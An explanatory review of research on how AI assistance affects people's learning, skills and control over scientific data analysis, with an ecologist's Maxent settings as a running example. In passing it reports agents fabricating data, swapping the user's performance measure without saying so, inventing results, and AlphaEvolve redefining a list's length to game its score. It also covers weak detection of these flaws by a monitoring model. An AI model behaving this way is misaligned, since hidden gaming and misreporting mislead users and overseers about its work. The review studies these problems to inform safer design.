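Overall accuracy also obscured a dangerous difference in how many cancers trainees found. Those who had the AI only on the 30 scans found 71% of the cancers, compared with about 79% for those who never had it, but were more accurate overall because they raised far fewer false alarms. Trainees who had the AI both times found at least as many cancers as those who never had it.

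He and colleagues argue that the AI workshop also taught trainees when to trust the AI, but the evidence for this is mixed. Among trainees who had the AI for the 30 scans, those who also had it in the workshop were less likely to reject its correct diagnoses (15.5% against 22.8%) but no more likely to reject its wrong ones (65.5% against 66.7%). A difference in their favour appeared only when the researchers treated an AI probability of 95% or more as a cancer diagnosis.

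The second experiment had 240 new trainees. One group used the AI for the first 15 scans and worked without it for the last 15. On those last 15 they got 87.7% right, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had the AI, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. This gain is larger than the workshop produced, and these trainees learned while doing the task, as users of scientific software usually do.

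Another group had a workshop with less explanation, in which they saw the outlined nodule and the probability of cancer but not the other features. Without help, they got 82.4% of the last 15 scans right, again compared with 77.8%, though their confidence was no better matched to their accuracy. He and colleagues describe this effect as smaller than the one from the fully explained workshop. The gain in accuracy was larger, at 4.7 points against 3.2, but the two figures come from different trainees and different sets of scans. The second experiment shows that people can learn from examples and answers without being told the reasons. It had no group with the full explanation, so it can't show how much the missing features would have added.

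Checking with a colleague may also help less if both people learned Maxent from the same AI suggestions. The researchers calculated how often a majority vote of three trainees would be right. For trainees who had the AI only in the workshop, voting raised accuracy from 71.0% to 73.3%, but would have raised it to 79.7% if their errors had been independent. This 6.4-point shortfall was slightly larger than the 5.1-point shortfall for trainees who never had the AI, although a simpler count of shared errors was lower in the workshop group.

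These results depended on an AI that was usually right. In the experiment with invented tissue samples, people who had worked with a biased AI picked up many of its errors and kept making them after the researchers switched it off.

The trainees also took their test soon after the workshop, so nobody knows what they remembered a month later. They saw many cases in quick succession, each with the scan beside the AI's answer. An ecologist who sees a multiplier of 3.0 in a box doesn't see the evidence for it, and may not see another example until the next project. A developer could offer something closer to the workshop by including ten practice data sets, each showing the suggested value, the records and the resulting maps side by side.

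### When the AI can do the whole task

People seem to learn less when they can hand over the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to do two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they knew the concepts and could read the code and find errors in it.

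The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper gives the gap as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but all of its members finished both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time. The quiz measured understanding and didn't involve writing a new program, so we don't know how much worse the AI group would have been at that.

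The largest gap was on the questions about finding errors. Developers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, while those with AI ran into one. The developers without AI also had to fix the errors themselves, which probably gave them practice that the others missed. A smart default can also deprive users of practice, because an ecologist who never sees a badly fitted map has no chance to learn what one looks like.

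How developers used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%. Four had it write all the code and averaged 39%. Another four repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code; they averaged 24% and took the longest. The groups were tiny, and because the developers chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may simply have been keener to learn. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores, so making an ecologist retype a suggested multiplier would probably teach them little.

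The largest of these experiments tested how well pupils later worked without help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the pupils practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some had only their textbooks and notes, some had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a guarded version that gave hints instead of solutions.

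| | Practice with help, compared with textbooks and notes | Later exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Guarded tutor | 127% better | No detectable difference |

Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". The guarded tutor largely prevented the harm. It more than doubled practice scores but produced no detectable gain in the exam, so a developer who looked only at practice scores would have badly overestimated what pupils learned.

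Hints are one way to avoid harm, but people also learned from the lung cancer AI, which gave complete answers. He and colleagues think this is because trainees could always see the scan and had to combine it with the AI's estimate to reach a diagnosis, whereas a pupil can copy a solution without reading the question. The cash prizes for the most accurate trainees may also have helped. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in subject and kind of skill, and none varied only whether people could see the evidence.

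In a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, described by Fan, access to a general assistant also raised scores on a later test taken without help. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations, and most of it remained a week later. Those who gained were mainly people who had asked for explanations. In a trial of 120 people by Barcaui, those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. AI assistance can therefore help or harm learning, and a developer can't predict which from how well people do while they have it.

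### Finished work that its author can't explain

The experiment by Ma and colleagues shows how a lack of understanding can harm an analysis. Twenty data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company used the same agent. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task the company had used in hiring.

The instructions explained that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to invent a stand-in. The agent tended to build it from the same measurements it then used to make predictions. For example, if a program marks everyone who sends few emails as having left, it can "predict" departures from the number of emails almost perfectly. This mistake, called label leakage, produces high accuracy that isn't evidence the model can predict who will leave. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 made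 this mistake without noticing, including four who counted as experts in data science.

People who kept more control of the work understood it better (a correlation of 0.73) but finished less of it (a correlation of −0.59). Two designers with little expertise in data science completed every part of the task but got none of the questions testing their understanding right. They could not explain how their model worked or identify that the data lacked a record of departures.

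According to the abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for that is weaker. Participants with a good understanding of their work scored 62% for validity and the others 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The time limit also exaggerated the conflict between finishing and understanding, since job applicants had been given several days. A scientist with a month might both finish the work and understand it, but only if they went back to it after it already looked finished.

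Expertise helped but did not guarantee understanding. Experts averaged 51% on the questions about their own work and novices 22%, yet three of the eight experts scored zero. One of those three had handed the task to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Participants who were more comfortable delegating were more confident in their output, but it was no better than anyone else's. Two participants asked the AI to check its work and finished every part of the task, but neither found the leakage.

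The participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. Most caught errors that were plain from the text, such as leaving out people who should have been included. Almost nobody caught errors that could be found only by comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. Non-experts who are asked to "review the analysis" will probably review only the wording unless the interface points them to specific numbers and explains what to expect from them.

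### Losing a skill

Novices may fail to gain a skill, and experts may lose one. The best-known evidence for such a loss is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 article in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Some clinics now use an AI that marks possible growths on the screen.

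The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

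A fall of this size is unlikely to be luck, but the study can't show that the AI caused it. The researchers observed what happened when the centres changed their practice and did not randomly choose which doctors got the AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. For example, the patients examined without AI in the later months may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. The researchers adjusted for some differences, including patients' age and sex, but could not adjust for what they had not recorded. A comparison with similar centres that never introduced AI would have shown whether detection fell there too. An even better test would be to randomly give the AI to half of a large group of doctors and later test all of them without it.

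A newer trial in Norway did not find a loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used an AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
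| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. When they no longer had it, they found growths about as often as before, after adjustment for differences between patients, so there was no sign of learning or loss. But this trial wasn't randomised either, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order. The less experienced doctors had also gained more than a year of ordinary practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a growth to a small rise.

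Loss of skill after using AI is therefore a reasonable concern but not an established effect. It also matters less for scientific software if the user never had the skill. The ecologist's supervisor, who has tuned Maxent by hand for years, could lose that skill, but the main risk for the ecologist is never learning it, as Bainbridge foresaw for later generations of plant operators.

### Interfaces that teach

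One way to help beginners is to give them a reduced interface first. John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers tested this in 1984 with a commercial word processor. Their training version kept users out of the states where beginners typically got stuck. People learned substantially faster with it and did better on a test of how the system worked.

Errors are easier to spot in a word processor than in Maxent, though, because a beginner can see that a letter has printed wrongly, while a map made with a poor multiplier looks fine. Removing options can stop an ecologist from choosing settings that make no sense together, but it can't teach them about the settings it hides. A training version of Maxent could keep the multiplier visible, limit it to a sensible range and hide the other settings.

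Developers can also reveal advanced settings in stages, either when users ask for them or when they seem ready. *AutoAIViz* (Weidele, Weisz and colleagues, 2020) is an early and very small test of the first approach. Its display shows how an automated system searched for a good prediction model. Each line across the chart is one candidate model, and clicking on a step reveals the settings used there.

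Ten professional data scientists used the display for about 15 minutes to answer 17 questions, and got 88% of the answers right. Their average rating of their own understanding of such systems rose from 2.4 to 3.6 out of 5. Their trust rose from 2.7 to 3.3, but that change could be due to chance. There was no comparison group, so any introduction to the system might have done as much. People may also overestimate their understanding. Up to four of the ten gave wrong answers to the questions about detailed settings, which are the closest to an ecologist's problem.

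The participants did show some independence when Weidele and colleagues asked them to pick the best model. Half chose one that was slightly less accurate than the top-ranked model but faster and fairer between groups. The display and the ranked list below it both showed speed and fairness. A table of multipliers could similarly show how much land each map marks and how many held-back records it misses, to give the ecologist a reason to look past the top row. But *AutoAIViz* did not test choosing settings without help or unlocking them in stages, so it does not show whether either kind of staging teaches people to choose better.

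A third design makes help fade as the user improves. The program might fill in the multiplier for the first few species, then offer a range, then ask the ecologist to choose and comment on the choice. The nearest evidence comes from the trainees who lost the lung cancer AI after 15 scans and did better than those who had never had it. Their help stopped abruptly, so the experiment doesn't show that fading works better. The less experienced doctors in Norway kept no clear gain when their AI was taken away, which suggests that removing help isn't enough to make people learn.

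Fading help also makes results worse at first if people practise on real research. In the invented example used earlier, the default had an average loss of 2.9 and a novice's own choice had a loss of 4. Suppose ten unaided attempts would teach the ecologist to choose with a loss of only 2. Those attempts would add 11 points of loss compared with keeping the default, and each later analysis would save 0.9, so the ecologist would need 13 more analyses to come out ahead. Someone who maps two species a year would take more than six years to do that many. Practice data sets with known answers avoid most of this loss, because bad choices there don't affect research results.

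The program should also base the change on the user's skill, not on how many times they have run it. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, recommend that early-career researchers do the skill-building parts of their work without AI until they are competent, then rely on it more. This is the reverse of fading help, since the beginner starts with none. It suits a doctoral student who will use a method for years and has a supervisor to correct mistakes. An ecologist who works alone and needs only one map would probably make a worse map this way and gain little from it.

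Finally, a program can have users predict a result before it shows it. The ecologist might predict whether raising the multiplier from 1 to 3 will enlarge or shrink the sloth's range, then see both maps. If they were wrong, they would see that they had misunderstood something. The experiments on answering first in the previous section tested whether people followed bad advice, not whether they learned. Heidari and Mohseni also advise researchers to interpret their results before consulting AI, because doing so builds understanding, but they did not test this advice.

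A question alone may not help a novice much. Fan describes a trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Students who got specific directions had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who got only prompts to reflect, and students who got both did better still. Students often failed to act on reflective prompts, though revising more doesn't necessarily mean learning more. After the ecologist makes a prediction, the program should therefore explain what happened, for example that a stronger penalty made the model fit the recorded sites less closely and the predicted range spread.

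### How much a user has to understand

All this assumes that the ecologist ought to understand the method, which not everyone accepts. Heidari and Mohseni argue that researchers should adopt a method only once they understand it well enough to judge whether it fits their problem. An AI may propose a method, but its recommendation isn't a sufficient reason to use it. They assume that AI is better than people at the main tasks of science, but hold that science should still leave people able to explain, challenge and correct its findings.

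One objection is that nobody can understand every tool they use. Few researchers could compute by hand what their statistical software computes, and biologists rely on microscopes without being able to derive the optics. Requiring people to master regularization before using Maxent would also leave some species unmapped, and users would spend much of their study time on details that never affect a result. On this view, a scientist needs good evidence that a tool is reliable, but can leave it to others to understand how it works.

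Heidari and Mohseni reply that when researchers stopped doing a calculation themselves, other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, usually understood it, and anyone could question them. An AI can take over a task without anyone understanding how it did it. Heidari and Mohseni also require only that the scientific community as a whole keeps the understanding, so an ecologist may depend on someone else's knowledge.

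By that standard, an ecologist who keeps Maxent's default multiplier is trusting experts in the ordinary way, because its developers can explain it and critics have tested it. A value from a language model is different if nobody can say where it came from. But an analysis can still go wrong when specialists understand the method behind it. Specialists understood the formulas for brain-imaging clusters, yet laboratories used them for years with a threshold at which the formulas failed.

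The two views differ less than they seem to, because judging whether a method fits takes much less knowledge than understanding how it works. The ecologist doesn't need to understand the mathematics of Maxent, but does need to know that the multiplier controls how tightly the map follows the records, that changing it may change the predicted range, and that records clustered along roads can bias the map. An interface could teach this in a few minutes using the ecologist's own maps.

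How much a user needs to know also depends on the parameter. A wide range of values for t-SNE's exaggeration factor gives similar maps, so a biologist needs only evidence that the default works. When a cut-off depends on the purpose of the map, only the ecologist can judge whether it fits. The multiplier falls between these two cases. An ecologist who can't judge it would do better to find a co-author who can than to study it hurriedly for a week or trust the program blindly.

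Heidari and Mohseni suggest using examinations, talks and replies to reviewers, where the community already checks understanding, to test whether people can answer for their work without AI. This is practical, but the test is too easy to pass. Most of the data analysts in Anthropic's trial repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, and an ecologist could likewise memorise a good defence of a multiplier of 3. A developer or supervisor would learn more by giving the ecologist a new set of records for which 3 is a poor choice and seeing whether they notice.

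## Keeping decisions with the user when an agent runs the analysis

A settings panel has a box for Maxent's multiplier, but an agent may set the multiplier in a script, along with dozens of other values, and hand over a finished map. The ecologist then reviews the map without seeing most of the choices behind it.

An agent's report may not mention all the decisions the agent made. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two systems that carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper by themselves. Both occasionally made up extra data or used only part of the data they had received, and did not report this in their papers. In some cases, a system also replaced the performance measure the user had specified with another.

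Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for flaws of this kind. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, little better than chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Agents have improved a great deal since 2025 and may now document their choices better, but a user who has only the finished report can't check whether they do.

A finished result also doesn't show how easily it could have been different. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents analyse three data sets almost 5,000 times, using four language models and several sets of instructions. For each data set, the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate stayed the same. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, for example because the agent had invented results. The remaining runs still disagreed. On a question about television news and political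 views, some estimated a positive effect and others a negative one. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results can differ even when the request is identical, so an ecologist who asks an agent for a map sees only one of several it could have made.

### Agents at two X-ray facilities

European XFEL, near Hamburg, and the Advanced Photon Source (APS), near Chicago, produce intense X-rays that visiting scientists use to study matter. Many visitors are not experts in the facilities' software, and both facilities are building agents to help them.

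*From Overload to Insights* (Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 challenges in analysing data after an experiment, based on a focus group and interviews with managers, staff and visitors at European XFEL. Visitors face seven of these, such as unclear aims, unfamiliar procedures and scattered documentation. Staff face the other six, and often struggle to work out what a visitor wants to find out. An agent has the same difficulty, and it can't choose suitable settings without knowing the visitor's aim.

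The team built two prototypes. The first was a chat assistant inside a computational notebook, with access to the documentation of one software library. It wrote code that called the library incorrectly and could not test or repair it. The second combined existing tools into an agent that searched several sources, showed a checklist of planned steps, and wrote and ran code on the facility's computers. Thirteen staff members each tried the agent for an hour on a problem of their own.

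One of the resulting 14 design recommendations is to forbid the agent from hard-coding default values for input that the user must supply. An agent that lacks a required value can usually get its code to run by filling in a plausible one, which gives the user a default that no developer chose. Another recommendation is to enforce rules with "hooks", ordinary code that runs at fixed points. Written instructions were not enough, because the agent followed them differently depending on the language model and the wording. A program that needs the ecologist's cut-off should therefore block the next step until it has one, rather than just telling the agent to ask.

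In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe the work at the APS. They recommend that the language model plan, explain and check the analysis while established software does the calculations. They also suggest giving agents read-only access to the facility's services at first, then letting them propose changes for review, and only later letting them carry out selected procedures.

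The APS already gives agents more autonomy one procedure at a time. An agent surveyed two years of records to find which beam position monitors failed most often. After a specialist checked its method, staff saved the procedure so that anyone could request the same survey. The specialist approved only that procedure, and the agent was not given freedom to improvise on other problems.

### An X-ray absorption fit, step by step

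An agent called Dr. XAS is the APS example closest to the ecologist's problem. It analyses how strongly a sample absorbs X-rays of different energies. The absorption shows small ripples just above the energy at which an element starts to absorb strongly, and these ripples depend on how many atoms surround that element and how far away they are.

The software loads the spectrum, puts it on a standard scale and compares part of it with reference materials. It then extracts the ripples in the spectrum, calculates those that a proposed arrangement of atoms would produce, and adjusts the arrangement until the two sets match as closely as possible. A chatbot could report the outcome in one sentence, such as "each atom has six neighbours", but Du and colleagues want the user to see the steps behind it.

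The user first sees the fit ranges, which determine how much of the data the fit uses. One range covers the electron wavenumber *k*, which measures position along the ripples, and the other covers the distance *R* from the absorbing atom. Under a standard rule, the number of independent pieces of information is about 2Δ*k*Δ*R*/π, where Δ*k* and Δ*R* are the widths of the ranges. Widths of 9 and 2 give about 11. If the agent narrows the first range to 6 to avoid noisy data, the number falls to about 8, and a fit with nine adjustable values is no longer justified.

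The display also lists the values that the agent fixed or constrained. One of these is an amplitude factor, S₀². The height of the ripples depends on S₀² multiplied by the number of neighbours, so a single spectrum can't easily separate the two. Suppose their product is 4.8. The agent will get six neighbours if it fixes S₀² at 0.8, but five if it fixes S₀² at 0.96.

The fitted values come next, with their uncertainties, measures of fit quality, and the residuals (the differences between the data and the fit). Residuals can reveal a missing shell of atoms or a badly chosen range, but not a wrong S₀², because both values in the example fit equally well. The stated uncertainty doesn't include the choice between them either. Dr. XAS therefore puts a caveat about fixed assumptions such as S₀² next to the plots that specialists normally use.

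Du and colleagues describe how a user might hand over more of the work. The user first asks only for a plan, then approves particular steps, inspects the intermediate results, changes a constraint or a fit range, and reruns only the affected step. This display suits an expert, who knows why a fixed S₀² matters. A non-expert would probably need the caveat stated in terms of the result, such as "with another common value of S₀², the answer would be five neighbours".

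### Drafts that users expect to throw away

Approving a plan works only if users know what they want, and often they find out only by seeing an attempt. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that improves a program by generating and scoring many variants. Some rarely wrote code, so they were experts in the problem but not in the tool.

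An assistant turned each mathematician's description into a full specification, including the function that would score the results. The mathematicians treated the specification as a disposable draft. One deliberately avoided thinking long about the request, because correcting the assistant's guess seemed easier. They ran quick tests before starting a search that could take days, and a second agent looked for loopholes in the scoring.

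Loopholes were still common. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and redefined its length to get a better score. The mathematicians also soon had dozens of similar experiments and found it hard to tell them apart. The assistant sometimes damaged other parts of the code when asked to change one function.

A draft could help the ecologist too, as long as they are willing to discard it. Nobody can check a map of the sloth's future range the way a mathematician can often check a construction, so the ecologist has less reason to abandon a first version that looks finished. The ecologist could also anchor on the first multiplier when choosing later ones. Labelling the first map "draft" and making it from a small part of the data might reduce both risks, though Bäuerle and colleagues did not test this.

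Ai2, an institute that develops open AI models, interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026. Their concerns about trust fell under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. For data analysis, this means they want to know which methods an agent used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced.

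None of these design and interview studies tested over-reliance. They didn't plant errors to see whether people caught them, or compare users with and without these features. At European XFEL only staff tried the prototypes, and the closest to novices were two doctoral students. The participants there were willing to rely on an agent that cited sources, explained its actions and let them intervene, but people can feel comfortable with a design that does little to protect them. The studies are better evidence of what goes wrong in practice than of how well any remedy works.

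### A working procedure

The following procedure combines their suggestions with the experiments on reliance. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The ecologist states the conclusion that the analysis is meant to test, for example that the sloth's range will shrink by more than 30% in a warmer climate.
2. The agent lists the choices that could change this conclusion.
3. The ecologist gives a view on those choices before seeing the results.
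4. The agent makes the remaining choices, runs the analysis and logs who set each value.
5. The ecologist changes any step they disagree with, and the program reruns that step and everything that depends on it.

The second step is the hardest because 12 choices with three options each give 531,441 possible analyses. Changing one choice at a time takes only 25 runs, counting the original, and shows which choices can move the result across the 30% line on their own. But it misses choices that matter only in combination. Maxent's feature classes and multiplier are known to interact, so the agent should try all nine combinations of those two, which adds four runs.

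No list of analytic choices made in advance will be complete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 items recovered fell outside the list Bertran and colleagues used to classify what their agents did. In one case an unlisted choice changed the conclusion. After the run, the agent should therefore check its own code for unlisted choices and test those as well.

In the third step, the program can indicate that a choice matters without showing which way it pushes the result, so that the ecologist isn't tempted to pick the option that gives the result they hoped for. The ecologist should also be able to answer "I don't know", in which case the agent runs the analysis both ways. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) proposes something similar for AI contributions to research in general. At important decisions, the researcher stops to accept, revise, reject or defer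 the contribution, and records why. The paper suggests spending more effort on this when the consequences are serious, the subject is unfamiliar or the decision is hard to reverse. This proposal is also untested.

The ecologist should also leave the result they hope for out of the request. A request to "map the range under a warmer climate" is safer than one to "show how warming threatens the sloth". In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when agents were encouraged to hunt for support than when they were told the hypothesis was implausible. Telling them only that it was plausible made much less difference. But in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents that had taken on opposing beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data.

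When the ecologist changes a decision, the program should rerun the saved code with only that value changed. A new cut-off requires redrawing only the final map, while restoring a deleted record requires refitting the model. If the program instead sends the whole request to the agent again, the agent may also change something else, and the ecologist will not know which change moved the range. To avoid the mathematicians' trouble with versions, the program could label each map by how it differs from the last one ("as map 4, but with the mountain record restored").

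### Recording who set each value

Du and colleagues recommend logging each of an agent's tool calls, with the inputs and the result. This lets someone reconstruct the analysis, but it doesn't show who made the decisions. The entry "multiplier = 2" looks the same whether the ecologist compared three maps or never knew the setting existed. The invented log below records the difference.

| Setting | Value | Who set it | What the ecologist saw first |
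|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate records | 14 removed | Agent | Nothing |
| Record from high in the mountains | Kept | Ecologist, against the agent's suggestion | The record and the field notes |
| Rainfall | Annual | Agent suggested it, ecologist accepted | A reason, but no alternative |
| Multiplier | 2 | Ecologist | Maps at 1, 2 and 3 |
| Cut-off | 10 | Ecologist, before any suggestion | A question about missed sites |

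The program has to write these entries as each decision is made, because people don't reliably report afterwards how they decided. The analysts in Anthropic's trial credited themselves with choices that a coin toss had largely decided. Without the last column, "accepted by the user" could be used to shift blame from the developer to the ecologist. In this log, the ecologist can fairly answer for the multiplier and the cut-off. But they accepted annual rainfall without seeing the alternatives, so a reviewer with time to question only one setting might start there.

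### Why more approval requests can mean less control

Asking users to approve everything an agent does can keep them in charge, but it also interrupts them over trivial steps. Fuchs and colleagues saw this in their first sessions, when the agent kept asking for permission, even for harmless actions such as reading a file. They changed the prototype to ask mainly about editing and running code, so that people would save their attention for critical decisions. They also recommend deciding in advance which actions need approval.

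Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, two of which the ecologist would reject after checking them properly. Checking all 100 at 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes, and 98 of those checks change nothing. Few people would keep that up for long. If the program could narrow the list to ten actions that include the two bad ones, the ecologist could spend two minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes. But if the shorter list leaves out a bad action, nobody will check it, so the full log still has to be available.

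The evidence that too many requests make people careless is thin. Fuchs and colleagues observed the overload but did not measure whether people caught more mistakes when there were fewer requests. The student experiment described earlier points the same way, since almost as many students accepted all eight suggestions one by one as accepted them with a single button. A direct test would plant a bad action among 10 requests for one group and among 100 for another.

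Asking the user only about risky actions is also not enough, because an action that is harmless to the computer can still ruin the analysis. If the agent reads last year's sloth records instead of this year's, it damages no files, but every later step will be wrong. An ecologist who approves "run the script" has agreed to let the code run, but probably hasn't noticed the multiplier inside it. Scientific software needs one list of actions that could damage files or equipment and a separate list of choices that could change the conclusion.

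It must also be clear which program is responsible for getting the operator's approval. At the APS, one program that passes an agent's commands to the instruments has no approval step, because its developers want approvals to happen in the program the operator is using. Du and colleagues warn that if the operator's program has no approval step either, the agent will move the equipment without any review.

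### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can override or stop the systems. This duty has not started yet. An amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, changed the timetable. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring. For high-risk AI built into products, which can include medical devices, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

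Most scientific software will not fall under Article 14 even then. The Act exempts AI systems built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose agent doesn't qualify for that exemption just because an ecologist uses it, but mapping a sloth's range is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Developers whose research tool later becomes a hospital product would need to check again whether Article 14 applies.

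In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration interprets this condition in its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026. The condition requires only that clinicians be able to check the recommendations, and the experiments on faulty advice suggest that many won't check even when they can.

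### When every laboratory accepts the same suggestion

Many users accepting the same suggestion can cause a problem, even if each user's decision is reasonable. Scientists trust a finding more when several laboratories report it, partly because different teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. If all the teams took their settings from one agent, they could easily make the same mistake, and their agreement would be weaker evidence. Similarly, Du and colleagues note that when agents share information, several of them repeating a claim from one logbook entry does not corroborate it.

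Suppose a laboratory's estimate contains one error from its data and another from its settings, each with a variance of 1. If ten laboratories choose their settings independently, and the errors are as likely to be too high as too low, the average of their estimates has an error variance of (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. If all ten use the same settings, the data errors still average out but the settings error does not, so the variance is 1/10 + 1 = 1.1. The laboratories would also agree more closely, even though their average would typically be further from the truth.

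A shared default can still be better if its error is small enough. In this example, the ten laboratories do better with the same settings if the variance of the error from those settings is below 0.1. Laboratories also don't choose independently, because they copy settings from each other's papers and use the same few programs.

The Neuroimaging Analysis Replication and Prediction Study (NARPS), published in 2020, shows how much variation between analyses could disappear. Seventy teams received the same brain scans and tested the same nine hypotheses about where activity would appear. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams found a significant result, for three others only about 6% did, and for the other five between 21% and 37% did. On average across the hypotheses, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority.

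If all 70 teams had accepted one agent's suggestions, they would presumably have agreed on all nine hypotheses. But a workflow picked at random from the 70 they actually used would, on average, have given a different answer from the majority on almost two of them. Readers would have seen the agreement without any sign that other defensible analyses gave different answers.

The counter-argument is that much of this variation isn't worth keeping. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Go Figure* that the NARPS comparison reduced each team's brain map to a yes or no for every hypothesis. Two teams with nearly the same map can give opposite answers if one result falls just above the significance threshold and the other just below it. When Taylor and colleagues also displayed the activity below the threshold, most of the maps showed similar patterns at different strengths, with a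 few outliers. They conclude that the thresholds caused most of the apparent disagreement.

Some variation between teams also comes from avoidable mistakes. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, identify three pitfalls that contributed to the differences in such studies and suggest how to avoid them. A good agent could remove many of these mistakes without harming science. But a suggestion shared by all the teams also removes defensible differences, and an outside reader can't tell whether agreement reflects fewer mistakes or the loss of those differences.

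It is unclear how much variation agents would remove. In Anthropic's trial, the agent nearly always made the same choices when left to decide on its own. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents disagreed widely, but they used different models and instructions. Laboratories that all use one popular model with ordinary requests would probably resemble the first case more than the second, although nobody has compared real laboratories.

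One remedy is for each laboratory to run several defensible analyses and report how the conclusion varies. Bertran and colleagues recommend this for AI-generated analyses, along with publishing the prompts. Alternatively, the program could pick at random between equally defensible options, tell the user it has done so, and record the choice. Different laboratories would then use different settings, and someone who later combined their results could estimate how much the setting mattered. A user might reasonably object to a random choice, so the program should let them choose instead. In either case, publishing the log of who set each value would help readers see whether ten matching results came from ten separate decisions or from one suggestion that ten people accepted.
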